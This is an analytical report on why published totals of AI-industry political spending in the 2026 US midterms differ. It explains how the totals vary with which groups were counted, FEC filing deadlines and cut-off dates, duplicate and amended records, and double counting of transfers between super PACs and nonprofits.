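Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) selects groups by who funds them. It reports that a small set of AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and nonprofits ahead of the midterms. That total combines money from Anthropic and from OpenAI's president, who fund opposing networks. The study describes the giving as an effort to elect candidates who will advance the donors' policies. If the total includes Anthropic's two gifts to Public First Action, which came to $40 million, that description can't apply to all of the money, because Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending those gifts on elections.

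White's tracker also relies mainly on funding. According to Tech Influence Watch's *Frequently asked questions*, White includes companies that build or deploy AI models, data center businesses and the funds that substantially back them, if they have made significant contributions reportable to the FEC. Executives, senior employees and major investors count if their donations appear connected to their role. White describes these as judgment calls. The site also distinguishes money reaching AI-aligned committees from all political giving by people and companies with large AI interests. Much of that giving goes to ordinary party committees and does not belong in a count of AI super PACs.

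Transformer's *About This Tracker* describes a hand-picked list of PACs "with known ties to the AI industry". Transformer identified them from filings, news reports and company disclosures, and labels each one "pro-innovation" or "pro-safety" based on its policy positions.

PaidForPolitics and Newsweek also divide groups by their position on AI policy. This works badly for the PACs that large technology companies run in their own names, because they give directly to candidates, and a donation to a candidate doesn't show what the company wants done about AI. These PACs would clearly qualify as AI-linked under a funding test. PaidForPolitics puts the PACs of Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic in a separate category, with $2.4 million in donations to campaigns.

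The Intercept's analysis and CNBC's July analysis covered named networks. This kind of count is the easiest to check because readers can look up the same few committees, but it leaves out groups that start outside those networks, as several did in 2026.

### Public First

An AI company backs the Public First network, but the network supports stricter AI rules, so it counts toward an "AI-linked" total but not a "pro-AI" one. Leaving out this one network lowers PaidForPolitics' total for the cycle by 43 percent, from $62.8 million to $36.0 million. The effect is much smaller for the general election, on which Public First had spent only $1.1 million by October 26.

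The network's super PACs are hard to classify even under a funding test. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* reported that Public First PAC raised about $3.4 million in the second quarter of 2026, including more than $2 million from employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The PAC passed $3.3 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, which received nearly $10 million more from Public First Action in the same quarter. About three-quarters of the money from these two sources therefore came from a nonprofit that doesn't name its donors, and the rest came through a committee that does.

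White's page on the networks describes Public First as funded chiefly by Anthropic. That is a fair description of the whole network, including its nonprofit, but outsiders cannot confirm it for the super PACs that bought the ads. An analyst who required proof that AI money funded each ad could count only a small part of Jobs and Democracy PAC's spending.

Newsweek's term "AI-skeptic" fits the network awkwardly too, since some of its known donors build AI for a living.

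### Groups outside the two networks

The choice of groups can change which side appears to have spent more. CNBC found that Leading the Future had spent more than $24 million by the end of June, compared with $20 million for Public First. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026), published on June 26, used Transformer's wider lists of groups and showed the "pro-safety" side ahead, with nearly $28 million against $22 million. Transformer must have counted roughly $8 million from safety groups outside Public First.

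One of these was probably Guardrails Alliance. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that two Democratic operatives formed this super PAC in June to oppose Leading the Future. It has received money from current and former OpenAI employees and from John O'Farrell, a former general partner at Andreessen Horowitz. Its other backers include union members and AI safety researchers. On October 7, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) reported the group's first general-election purchases, which totaled $1.2 million against two Republicans and a Democrat, all of whom Leading the Future had supported.

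Citation Needed lists Guardrails Alliance among "artificial intelligence industry committees", although the group exists to fight the industry's largest super PAC. The label makes sense only if it refers to the source of some of the group's money. PaidForPolitics leaves the group out, even though the group plainly favours stronger regulation. The site seems to name its two sides by policy but count only one network on each.

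The super PAC You Can Push Back is harder to classify. Its founder, Chris Larsen, is a billionaire cryptocurrency investor, so a strict funding test would count its money as crypto money. But it spent the money supporting Alex Bores, who was running on AI regulation. White lists it as an AI committee, and Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* lists it as pro-safety. PaidForPolitics doesn't list it.

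OpenSecrets may also have counted You Can Push Back. WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026) gives OpenSecrets' figures as $43.3 million for all AI-focused super PACs, $23.5 million for Leading the Future and $16.6 million for Public First. The two networks account for $40.1 million of the total, leaving $3.2 million for other groups. Michigan Public carried a version of the story with the same three figures before the New York primary, when You Can Push Back had spent nearly $2 million. That spending could make up more than half of the remaining $3.2 million, but the story doesn't name the other groups in OpenSecrets' total.

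Meta's super PACs would count as AI-linked under any test based on funding, but they work on state elections, which counts of congressional spending leave out. Including state-level groups makes the total much larger. Tech Oversight Project's *Tracking Big Tech's AI Super PACs* (2026) covered 17 PACs, used tax records as well as FEC filings, and put spending at more than $54 million by June 12. That is over $10 million more than OpenSecrets' figure, even though OpenSecrets' figure appeared later.

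Counting Fairshake, a crypto super PAC, would raise the total far more than counting any of these groups. Andreessen Horowitz funds both Fairshake and Leading the Future, and Josh Vlasto helps run both. White tracks AI and crypto spending on one site partly because of these ties, and says the two industries' PACs increasingly appear to coordinate spending. Davis-Diver (2026) found in *In Ohio, Crypto Revenge Spending Runs Into a Data Center Backlash* that Fairshake had spent more than $55 million against Sherrod Brown, the Democratic Senate candidate. Adding the spending on that one race would have nearly doubled The Intercept's total of $59.2 million for both AI networks over the cycle.

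A count could reasonably leave out Fairshake, since its stated concern is crypto law and it targeted Brown over crypto policy. But Brown told supporters that the money came from the "crypto/data center crowd". Shared donors alone aren't enough to decide whether Fairshake should be counted, because Andreessen Horowitz invests in many industries.

| Group | OpenSecrets' AI total | Tech Influence Watch | PaidForPolitics' AI page |
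|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future network | Included | AI | Lighter regulation |
| Public First network | Included | AI | Stronger regulation |
| You Can Push Back | Possibly included | AI | Not listed |
| Guardrails Alliance | Unknown | AI | Not listed |
| Meta's state-level super PACs | Outside its congressional total | Outside its federal count | Not listed |
| Fairshake | Apparently excluded, given the small remainder | Crypto | Not listed |

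### The Bores primary

These choices made a large difference in the Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, where several of the borderline groups spent money. Published totals for the race range from under $10 million to more than $29 million.

| Source | Groups | Timing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Both networks, You Can Push Back and Dream NYC | Early June | $9.67 million |
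| Michigan Public | Groups linked to OpenAI and Anthropic | Just before June 23 | More than $15 million |
| Rogelberg | Leading the Future and "pro-safety" super PACs | June 26 | $27 million |
| WYSU | Groups linked to OpenAI and Anthropic | Updated July 14 | More than $23 million |
| WYSU | "AI and tech groups" | Updated July 14 | More than $29 million |
| Sledge | Both networks | October 29 | $21.3 million |
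| PaidForPolitics | Both networks | Through November 11 | $23.2 million |

The effect of dates is clearest when the list of groups stays the same. The total for the same two networks in the same race more than tripled in a few weeks. Transformer's early figures show $4.17 million from Think Big and $3.01 million from Jobs and Democracy PAC, or about $7.2 million together. They had spent more than $15 million by the eve of the primary, and the updated NPR story on WYSU's site reports more than $23 million.

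After the primary, the date of a count should have made little difference, and the remaining variation comes mostly from which groups were counted. By Stan's figures, the two networks spent about $23 million. You Can Push Back spent another $3.3 million and Guardrails Alliance $285,000. Adding those two brings the total to nearly $27 million, in line with Rogelberg's figure. Jenkins, citing White's tracker, likewise counts three groups that spent nearly $19 million in support of Bores. A wider list therefore adds about $3.6 million, while counting a few weeks later could add $16 million.

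NPR's $29 million is at least $2 million higher still, and its story doesn't list the groups included in that total. Dream NYC, a super PAC that Transformer counts as pro-safety, could account for part of the difference, since it had spent about $580,000 supporting Bores by early June. In a statement on primary night, Bores also said that opponents had spent "over $10 million" on the race, about $2 million more than Leading the Future reported. If NPR counted that additional opposition money as well, the two amounts would roughly close the gap.

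Sledge and PaidForPolitics both covered the two networks, so a different list of groups can't explain the $1.9 million gap between their totals. The gap seems to come from Jobs and Democracy PAC's spending on Bores, which Jenkins puts at $13 million and PaidForPolitics at $15.0 million. Adding Leading the Future's $8.2 million to Jenkins's figure gives $21.2 million, almost exactly Sledge's total.

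Repeated entries in the filings may explain the difference. Citation Needed's list shows Jobs and Democracy PAC paying $294,142 for digital ads six times between June 15 and June 17, and several other amounts recur in the same few days. Counting each of these amounts only once would remove about $2.5 million, which is more than the difference. The PAC may have bought its ads in equal instalments, in which case the higher figure is right. But if some filings reported the same purchase twice, removing the duplicates would give a total like Sledge's.

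### CNBC's October total

CNBC counted nearly $15 million in general-election spending by October 20. The Intercept reported that the two big networks had spent $8.5 million by October 26. CNBC's count is about $6.5 million higher, even though it ended six days earlier. The gap on October 20 was probably more than $7 million, because Public First had only just begun its general-election spending by October 26.

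The Intercept doesn't seem to have missed a large sum from the two networks. Subtracting its $50.7 million for primaries from PaidForPolitics' final total of $62.8 million leaves about $12 million for the general election. Even after election day, the networks' total was below the figure CNBC had published two weeks earlier.

CNBC may have counted more groups. AI-skeptic groups spent more against Jon Husted, in Ohio's Senate race, than against any other candidate in Rouhandeh's analysis, so that race is an obvious place to look for the extra groups. But the best-documented AI groups entered it too late to be among them. Gold's *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans* (2026) reported on October 23 that a PAC called Tomorrow Together was moving into Senate races with $2.5 million in ads against Husted and Roger Marshall of Kansas. Guardrails Alliance began running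 digital ads against Husted on October 28, according to fromeach's *Super PAC answers Marc Andreessen's donations to Husted* (2026).

Other groups had started earlier. In August, *Greens take on Husted in $9M Ohio Senate race ad campaign* (Cama, 2026) described three environmental groups criticising Husted over a utility company scandal. Adding their $9 million to Leading the Future's $7.4 million gives over $16 million, which is more than CNBC's total, so CNBC could have counted at most part of the $9 million. Groups campaigning about a utility scandal are also a poor fit for any list of AI groups.

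The Ohio Senate race was so expensive that a small change in classification could add millions of dollars to the AI-linked total. Semblen's *Ohio Senate 2026 ads* puts all outside spending against Husted at $127.5 million. Counting just 5 percent of that as AI-linked would add about $6.4 million.

Some of the missing money may have come from supporters of the industry. PaidForPolitics shows that American Mission spent $2.3 million on Darline Graham in South Carolina through November 11, the same amount that Bot Mutiny's summary implied for October 26. The network therefore spent almost nothing more on Graham after October 26, and Building the Future, the data center super PAC, must have supplied about $2.5 million of the final $4.8 million. This is further evidence that Newsweek's figure for Graham was higher than The Intercept's mainly because it included a second group.

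Truthdig's *Data Center Group Spent Millions to Influence Ohio Election* (2026) covered another pro-AI group, which spent at least $2.54 million on television ads.

| Group | Spending | Amount | Could CNBC have counted it by October 20? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails Alliance | Against Flint, Feely and Gomez | $1.2 million | Yes, if the group had reported it |
| Building the Future | For Graham | About $2.5 million | At least in part |
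| Data center group in Ohio | Television ads | At least $2.54 million | Unclear |
| Tomorrow Together | Against Husted and Marshall | $2.5 million | Probably not |
| Guardrails Alliance | Against Husted | Unknown | No |
| Environmental groups | Against Husted | $9 million | Only in part, and with a very broad list |

Guardrails Alliance and Building the Future could together account for at most $3.7 million of the $6.5 million. Adding the Ohio data center group brings the total to about $6.2 million, but only if its ads concerned a federal race and most of them ran before October 20.

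Newsweek's figures suggest that other groups were active as well. About $8.5 million of the opposition spending it counted came from AI-skeptic groups outside the Public First network. Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance account for perhaps $3.7 million of that, so groups that Newsweek didn't name must have spent nearly $5 million. If CNBC also counted those groups, and they had spent most of that money by October 20, the gap would close.

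White's tracker also implies that groups outside the two networks spent about $16 million over the cycle. You Can Push Back and Guardrails Alliance spent only about $3.6 million of this on Bores, which leaves more than $12 million for other races. The outside spending was large enough to explain CNBC's total, though much of it may have come too late to be included.

Alternatively, CNBC may have kept its July list of groups and treated everything they spent from July onward as general-election money. In its July analysis, available through the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, CNBC found that the two largest groups had spent at least $44 million through June. The Intercept's figures for the same two networks add up to $59.2 million by October 26. The difference is $15.2 million, very close to CNBC's October total.

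The two networks were still spending on some primaries and runoffs in July and August, so a count made this way would include money that The Intercept assigned to primaries. The close match could also be partly luck, because CNBC reported the $44 million as a minimum and the two outlets may have handled repeated filings differently. This is still the simpler explanation, because it relies on groups that CNBC is known to have counted, while the other requires several million dollars from groups that nobody has named.

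CNBC might also have included ads that name a candidate shortly before an election without asking for a vote. Groups report these to the FEC separately from independent expenditures. In July, Public First Action announced $15 million in support for a dozen Republican members of Congress, according to Jenkins. The nonprofit could have spent some of that on such ads, though no published count shows that it did.

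### Ads about AI and ads made with AI

Two other large figures from the autumn are based on what advertisements contained or how they were produced, regardless of who paid for them, although they can look like competing totals for AI-linked spending.

Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) cites an estimate of $60 million in spending on ads that mentioned AI or tech company accountability, across more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races. Much of this was Democratic campaigning against the industry. In North Carolina's 1st District, for example, an ad attacked the Republican Laurie Buckhout for being backed by an AI super PAC. That ad belongs in the $60 million, but it counts as AI-linked spending only if an AI-linked group paid for it. American Mission's ads for Buckhout are AI-linked whether or not they mention AI.

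The Wesleyan Media Project, which studies political advertising, published a figure of $137 million in October, compared with less than $50,000 for the 2024 cycle. According to Greenwood (2026), in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*, the figure covers 220 ads that campaigns and political groups made at least partly with AI tools. Republican advertisers produced 81 percent of the ads. Rogelberg (2026) covered the same research for Fortune in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*. Fortune's page title shortens the subject to "AI ads", which readers could easily take to mean ads paid for by the AI industry. Wesleyan counted ads by how they were made, so its total would exclude a Think Big commercial filmed with human actors but include a commercial about taxes that a candidate with no connection to the industry made with an AI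 tool.

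## Filing deadlines and cut-off dates

Two analysts who counted the same groups and elections could still publish different totals if they checked the FEC's records on different days. Committees file periodic reports that cover everything they raised and spent over a fixed period, but these may not become public until months after a purchase. They also file 24- and 48-hour reports, which arrive within days but cover only independent expenditures.

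### The 2026 reporting calendar

In an election year, a PAC can choose to file periodic reports quarterly or monthly, according to FEC's *2026 Quarterly reports*. Leading the Future files quarterly. The report that Leading the Future (2026) submitted for January to March is dated April 15, the last permitted day. For the autumn, quarterly filers had these deadlines:

| Report | Period covered | Deadline |
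|---|---|---|
| October quarterly | July 1 to September 30 | October 15 |
| Pre-general | October 1 to October 14 | October 22 |
| Post-general | October 15 to November 23 | December 3 |
| Year-end | November 24 to December 31 | January 31, 2027 |

Monthly filers had until October 20 to report on September, according to the FEC's calendar for them.

Some quarterly filers could skip the pre-general report. Under the FEC's *General election report notice for quarterly filing PACs and parties (2026)*, only committees that made general-election contributions or expenditures from October 1 to 14, or had not yet disclosed earlier ones, had to file it. For the other quarterly filers, the post-general report covers October 1 to November 23.

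The rules for rapid reports changed in mid-October. The FEC's *24- and 48-Hour Reports of Independent Expenditures periods* gives October 14 as the last day of the 48-hour period. Through that day, the threshold was $10,000 and the deadline was 48 hours. From October 15 to November 1, the threshold was $1,000 and the deadline was the end of the next day.

The threshold applies to a running total for each race, and the FEC tells committees to add money spent for a candidate to money spent against that candidate's opponent. The fictional Bright Harbor PAC could spend $6,000 supporting Maria Lopez in September without filing a rapid report, but another $5,000 against her opponent would take it over the threshold. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), it would then have to file again each time it spent a further $10,000 on the same election.

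Some spending never appears in a rapid report. A committee that spends $8,000 on a race in September doesn't have to file one, and neither does a committee whose ad first runs on November 2 or 3. Committees had until December 3, a month after the vote, to disclose those last-minute ads.

Rapid reports also don't show who gave the committee its money. Readers have to wait for a periodic report to see donors, transfers and cash. On June 4, for example, the independent expenditures in Transformer's *Leading the Future* tracker were current to that day, but the tracker's cash figure of $51.14 million was the balance on March 31.

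A filing from the Bores primary shows how much spending a rapid report can disclose before the next quarterly report. Jobs and Democracy PAC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), filed on June 10, lists $209,268.79 in digital ads and $212,520.26 in television ads supporting Alex Bores, and gives a running total of $3.9 million for the race. Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* puts the final amount at $15.03 million, so by that count the committee spent about $11 million in the last two weeks before the primary. The committee's next quarterly report wasn't due until July 15, three weeks after Bores lost.

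### Counts made in late October

CNBC's count of nearly $15 million had a cut-off date of October 20. The latest periodic reports available then covered the period through September 30, and pre-general reports weren't due until October 22, so CNBC had to use rapid reports for anything spent in October. Its count could have missed ads that first ran on October 20, because committees had until the end of October 21 to report them.

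The simpler explanation for CNBC's total is that it counted everything its two July groups had spent since the end of June. The calendar also suggests how this might have happened. The October quarterly reports begin on July 1, so adding them to the rapid reports for October 1 to 20 would cover exactly that period. However, committees enter an election code for each purchase in both kinds of report, so CNBC could also have used the codes to remove the summer primaries.

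Newsweek's dates are less clear. Rouhandeh cites "Q3" filings for the Darline Graham figure, and those stop at the end of September. If the $29 million total also stops then, Newsweek's count ends almost three weeks before CNBC's.

The total must include October spending. It includes $18.5 million for Republicans, but American Mission, Leading the Future's Republican affiliate, had spent only $16.3 million by November 11, according to PaidForPolitics. The rest most likely came from Building the Future, the data center super PAC. Transformer's *Building the Future* shows that the super PAC had spent nothing by September 30 and later spent $2.51 million, all of it supporting Graham. Its first ads ran in mid-October, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*.

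White's page also showed, in early December, that Leading the Future's network had spent $18.8 million supporting Republicans and $10.6 million supporting Democrats, or $29.4 million in all. Newsweek's figures were $18.5 million and $11 million, close enough to suggest that it counted this network's supportive spending up to a few days before October 30. "Q3" was probably a loose label for data that combined quarterly reports with newer rapid ones.

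The comparison also makes it more likely that Newsweek left out the money spent against Bores, since White lists that $8.2 million separately. White's $10.6 million includes about $2.5 million for Jesse Jackson Jr. and Melissa Bean, so Newsweek's total probably includes that money too, even though the article says only one Democrat received more than $1 million.

### Amendments and duplicate records

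By late October, an analyst needed both kinds of report, but many purchases appeared in both. Suppose Bright Harbor PAC makes three purchases for the general election:

| Purchase | In periodic reports by October 26 | In rapid reports by October 26 | Correct amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaflets for a Senate candidate, September 10 | $8,000 | None | $8,000 |
| Television ad for Lopez, October 6 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
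| Online ad for Lopez, October 20 | None | $40,000, amended to $36,000 | $36,000 |

The PAC has spent $104,000. An analyst who uses only periodic reports finds $68,000, because those reports miss the newest ad. An analyst who uses only rapid reports finds $96,000, because the leaflets cost too little to require a rapid report. An analyst who adds up every entry, including both versions of the amended report, gets $204,000, nearly twice the true amount.

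Committees often amend their reports, partly because they may have to report an ad before they know its final price. In the 2024 cycle, for instance, ProPublica's *Republican Accountability Pac Independent Expenditures* listed Facebook advertising with the word "estimate" beside the purpose. An analyst who downloads the data before the committee corrects such an entry will get a slightly different total than one who downloads it later.

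Transformer's tracker checks for new filings every six hours and replaces a report when the committee amends it. If the committee files a correction as a new report instead of an amendment, a program may count both the original and the correction.

Deleting every repeated amount isn't safe either, because a committee can buy several ads at the same price. The running total on each form is a better check. In Jobs and Democracy PAC's June 10 report, it rises from $3,691,938.50 to $3,904,458.76, and the increase is exactly the cost of the television ads. If a later filing listed the same ads without raising the running total, the new entries would almost certainly be duplicates. The same check could help settle whether the committee's six entries of $294,142 were separate purchases.

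That question still affected published totals in the autumn. On October 22, Citation Needed's *Public First* put the network's support for Bores at $13.2 million, $1.8 million less than Transformer's tracker showed on December 1. If Transformer's figure contains duplicates, they were probably in filings the committee hadn't marked as amendments.

Other totals were lower in later counts. PaidForPolitics listed $19.7 million in spending by Think Big through November 11, but Transformer's *Think Big* showed $18.79 million on December 1. For Jobs and Democracy PAC, the figures were $18.9 million and $18.49 million. A committee's total spending can't fall, so the two sites must have handled some records differently. Their figures for the Bores race agree for both committees, so the difference arises elsewhere.

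Trackers can also make mistakes by combining candidates' records. In early December, White's page listed $5.2 million in spending on Darline Graham, about $400,000 more than on the day after the election. American Mission's total had hardly changed since November 11, and the earlier figure already included Building the Future's $2.5 million. The increase is close to the $374,286 that American Mission had spent on her brother Lindsey, so the tracker may have merged their records.

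### Growth after October 20

Leading the Future's general-election spending was $7.4 million on October 26 in Bot Mutiny's summary and roughly $10 million in the WIRED figure that Stan cites. This looks like growth of about a third in eight days.

Much of the increase may have come from adding a committee to the count. White and Transformer both place Building the Future in Leading the Future's network. The Intercept seems to have left it out, since the amount it implies for Graham matches American Mission's spending alone. Adding Building the Future's $2.5 million to the $7.4 million gives $9.9 million, almost exactly WIRED's figure. If WIRED included Building the Future, the rest of the network spent very little in the final week. Building the Future had also begun advertising before October 26, so some of its spending was not late.

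On July 9, Citation Needed listed $24.7 million in independent expenditures by the network. In early December, it listed $37.6 million. If WIRED is right, about $10 million of the $12.9 million increase went to the general election. The remaining $3 million or so would be spending on the last primaries and runoffs, plus any June spending the tracker hadn't recorded by July 9.

White's tracker listed $23.3 million in spending by the Public First network on October 22, and Transformer's figures for the network's two spending committees totaled $26.4 million on December 1. Comparing these totals directly would exaggerate the late growth, because $1.8 million of the difference comes from the conflicting figures for Bores. Only about $1.2 million seems to be new spending, including $599,445 that Jobs and Democracy PAC spent opposing the Republican Gabriel Evans.

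Most of the $1.1 million that The Intercept counted on October 26 probably appeared in the records within a few days, since Public First's network had started its general-election campaign only shortly before. A count on October 20 could therefore have shown almost none of this money, while a count a week later would have included nearly all of it.

The difference in dates explains little of the $14 million gap between CNBC and Newsweek. Public First's late spending doesn't belong in Newsweek's pro-AI total. Building the Future's does, but even if the committee had spent all of its $2.5 million after October 20, that would account for less than a fifth of the gap.

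### An old total with a new date

An article with a recent date can contain old figures. On June 22, the day before the Bores primary, Michigan Public carried an NPR report that gave OpenSecrets' total of $43.3 million for AI-focused super PACs. The version from KERA, the NPR station for North Texas, was marked "Updated August 24, 2026" but still said that the groups had "already spent" $43.3 million.

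By August, OpenSecrets' figure of $40.1 million for the two big networks was at least two months old. White's tracker already showed $45.5 million for them in July. KERA's version also described the June 23 primary as happening "on Tuesday".

NPR updated the main text of its story after the primary but left a picture caption unchanged. The text now gives a total of more than $23 million for spending on the Bores race by groups linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, while the caption still has the June version's figure of more than $15 million.

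The Intercept counted $59.2 million for the two networks by October 26, about $19 million more than OpenSecrets' $40.1 million. That increase took at least four months, and some of it probably came in the last days of the Bores primary. Someone who treated the OpenSecrets total as an August figure would conclude that the increase took two months, and would overestimate how quickly spending grew.

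### Filings available by early December

The independent-expenditure totals below are from December 1, except for American Mission's, which White's tracker showed a few days later. Periodic data, including donors and cash, ends much earlier.

| Committee | Network | Independent expenditures | Periodic data end on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think Big | Leading the Future | $18.79 million | October 14 |
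| American Mission | Leading the Future | $16.3 million | Not available |
| Building the Future | Leading the Future | $2.51 million | September 30 |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | Public First | $18.49 million | September 30 |
| Defending Our Values PAC | Public First | $7.88 million | September 30 |

Leading the Future's committees had spent about $37.6 million on independent expenditures over the cycle, and Public First's had spent about $26.4 million. The total is $64.0 million, or about $62 million using White's lower figure for Bores. Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* gives almost the same figure as PaidForPolitics' count from three weeks earlier, which suggests that the committee had little spending left to report.

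The different end dates for the periodic data fit the FEC's rules. Think Big's data run to October 14, as they would if it had filed a pre-general report. Public First's committees could skip that report if they spent nothing on the general election in the first half of October, and The Intercept's account suggests they didn't start that spending until later.

Cash figures were less reliable at this point. White's page showed $0 remaining for Leading the Future's network, probably because data was missing, since WIRED had reported that the network ended the cycle with just over $20 million.

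Post-general reports were due on December 3 and cover activity through November 23. They add the small purchases and last-minute ads that didn't require rapid reports. Building the Future spent $2.51 million in the election, but Transformer's tracker still showed it as having raised $0 on December 1, four weeks after the vote. The post-general report was the first periodic report in which the group had to name the donors who funded that spending.

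## Money that candidate-spending totals leave out

Besides making independent expenditures, the AI networks paid for ads that didn't call for electing any candidate, supported people running for state office, hired pollsters and consultants, and kept tens of millions of dollars in the bank. Counts like Newsweek's $29 million exclude this money, but some larger figures published during the campaign include parts of it.

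### Issue advertising by nonprofits

Leading the Future has a 501(c)(4) nonprofit called Build American AI. When the nonprofit launched, Axios reported in *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) that the group would spend millions of dollars on issue ads promoting the industry's agenda in Congress, mainly federal rather than state regulation. Build American AI later also paid social media influencers. In *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad Campaign* (2026), a press release based on a WIRED investigation, the Tech Oversight Project accused the nonprofit of running undisclosed ads on TikTok and Instagram.

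Because these ads promote the industry rather than a candidate, their cost does not appear in FEC data on independent expenditures, and nobody has published a total. Campaign Legal Center (2026), a watchdog group, wrote in a complaint to the FEC that Build American AI was reportedly spending "vast, undisclosed sums".

Newsweek therefore had little choice about leaving out this kind of advertising. But a count that excludes nonprofits still includes some of their money, because ads that a super PAC buys are independent expenditures even if a nonprofit funded them. Koltai found that Public First Action had given $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, $7.9 million to Defending Our Values PAC and $1 million to Public First PAC. Most of that $24.3 million paid for ads that appear in ordinary candidate totals.

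The rest of the nonprofit's budget is harder to trace. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) gave the group's own total at the end of June, and Anthropic's second gift in July would have brought it to about $100 million. Anthropic did not allow its $40 million to be used in elections. Subtracting that and the $24.3 million for the super PACs leaves about $36 million that the group could have spent on issue ads, staff or politics, or kept. The remainder is smaller if the announced total included gifts made directly to the group's super PACs.

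### State races

Groups report most spending on governors' and state legislative races to state agencies, not the FEC. In August, Jenkins cited a Tech Oversight Project estimate that more than $20 million in AI money, mostly from Meta and Google, had gone to state races. White's tracker showed $55.5 million in federal races at the time, so adding the state money would have raised the total by more than a third.

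A count of congressional spending should leave out money spent on races for governor. In Florida, Leading the Future pledged $5 million to support Byron Donalds, a Republican congressman running for governor, and Public First also ran ads for him. In Kansas, Leading the Future spent $800,000 supporting Ty Masterson, who won the Republican primary for governor.

Combining federal and state records could count some of the money twice. Campaign Legal Center searched Florida's database and found that Leading the Future was the only contributor to a state committee called American Mission Florida. Leading the Future's payment to that committee appears in federal records as a disbursement, and the committee's own spending appears in Florida's records.

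Some state figures also describe only planned spending. Jenkins reported that Meta's super PACs were prepared to spend $65 million on state candidates over the cycle, more than three times what all AI-linked groups were known to have spent on state races by August.

### Polls, consultants and other running costs

A super PAC has to pay for research, polls and advice before it knows which ads to buy. It reports these costs to the FEC as operating expenditures, without linking them to a candidate.

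Operating costs differed widely between Leading the Future's two main affiliates, Think Big (Democratic) and American Mission (Republican). By late April, according to Campaign Legal Center's complaint, Think Big had spent $4,988,061 on independent expenditures and $1,727,741 on operations, while American Mission had spent $4,123,003 and $243,185. A candidate-spending total therefore left out about 26 percent of Think Big's spending but less than 6 percent of American Mission's. Including operating costs increases Think Big's lead from $0.9 million to $2.3 million.

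Think Big's operating costs included about $600,000 each for polls and texting services. If the polls helped it choose which candidates to support, they were as much a part of its election campaign as its ads.

### Money raised but not spent

Fundraising totals are larger still because they include money that groups have not spent. Axios reported in July that Leading the Future still had $31 million available for the midterms. In August, White's tracker showed that AI-focused PACs had raised $107 million, nearly twice the $55.5 million they had spent on federal races.

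Announced totals can be higher than the amounts in FEC filings. In April, Leading the Future told Axios that it and its affiliated groups had raised more than $140 million. Two months later, Michigan Public reported that Leading the Future had raised just over $75 million. The rest may have gone to groups that don't report their donors to the FEC, such as Build American AI, or donors may have pledged it but not yet paid.

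A large reserve can still affect politics, since a candidate may avoid angering a group that could spend millions on the race. But it doesn't show how much the group spent, and Leading the Future could save the money for 2028.

### Counting the same dollars twice

Suppose a donor gives $100,000 to Harbor Alliance, a fictional parent super PAC. Harbor Alliance passes $70,000 to its affiliate, Bright Harbor PAC, and keeps $30,000. Bright Harbor PAC spends $60,000 on an ad for Maria Lopez and $10,000 on a poll.

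| What an analyst adds up | Total |
|---|---|
| Independent expenditures | $60,000 |
| Everything Bright Harbor PAC spent | $70,000 |
| The donor's gift | $100,000 |
| Harbor Alliance's transfer plus everything Bright Harbor PAC spent | $140,000 |

The last total is higher than the amount the donor gave because it includes $70,000 twice, once when the parent passes it on and again when the affiliate spends it.

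The same mistake would be much larger with real data. Koltai found that Leading the Future had disbursed about $52 million, including $20 million each to its affiliates Think Big and American Mission. Those two affiliates had made $35.1 million in independent expenditures by early December. Adding the two totals gives $87.1 million but counts about $35 million twice. In the Public First network, some dollars could be counted three times, because Public First Action gave money to Public First PAC, which passed nearly all of its funds to the committees that bought the ads.

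Double counting probably also explains a widely quoted figure of $125 million for Leading the Future's fundraising. Campaign Legal Center and Koltai both give that total for its main donors' gifts, citing FEC records. The complaint lists $50 million from Andreessen Horowitz, $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and $12.5 million each from Greg and Anna Brockman. But Leading the Future had disbursed about $52 million, and its whole network had $34 million left in October, so it can't have taken in much more than $86 million.

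Filings can list a firm's gift and then attribute the same money to its owners. If the founders' $50 million is the same money as the firm's $50 million, the real total is $75 million, which matches Michigan Public's June figure. Later donations could account for the rest of the $86 million.

### Payments through two Delaware companies

According to Bot Mutiny's summary of The Intercept's October analysis, American Mission reported spending $17.4 million through a Delaware company called Summit Ridge Media Group, and Think Big spent $21.3 million through another, Lantern Production Consultants. The payments total $38.7 million, almost $10 million more than Newsweek's total for all pro-AI groups.

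The totals need not match, because the $38.7 million includes everything that the super PACs bought through the companies, such as consulting and ads against candidates. Newsweek counted only independent expenditures, and probably only those supporting candidates. Figures from other counts account for almost the whole difference:

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Payments through the two companies | $38.7 million |
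| Subtract payments that were not independent expenditures | −$3.6 million |
| Subtract Think Big's spending against Alex Bores | −$8.2 million |
| Add Building the Future's spending for Darline Graham | +$2.5 million |
| Result | $29.4 million |

The $3.6 million is the difference between the payments and the two super PACs' $35.1 million in independent expenditures. This calculation assumes that all of their ad spending went through the companies, as it had when Campaign Legal Center checked in April. Using PaidForPolitics' higher figure for Think Big would reduce the $3.6 million to $2.7 million and raise the result to $30.3 million, which is still close to Newsweek's total.

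### The complaint about hidden vendors

Campaign Legal Center filed its complaint on May 5, when the payments totaled about $10.7 million. It alleges that the two companies are shells hiding the businesses that do the work. Both were formed on October 30, 2025, and use mail centers in Nevada as their addresses. Neither has a website or any known client outside Leading the Future's network. Yet the super PACs reported buying an unusually wide range of services from them, including polling, direct mail and television advertising.

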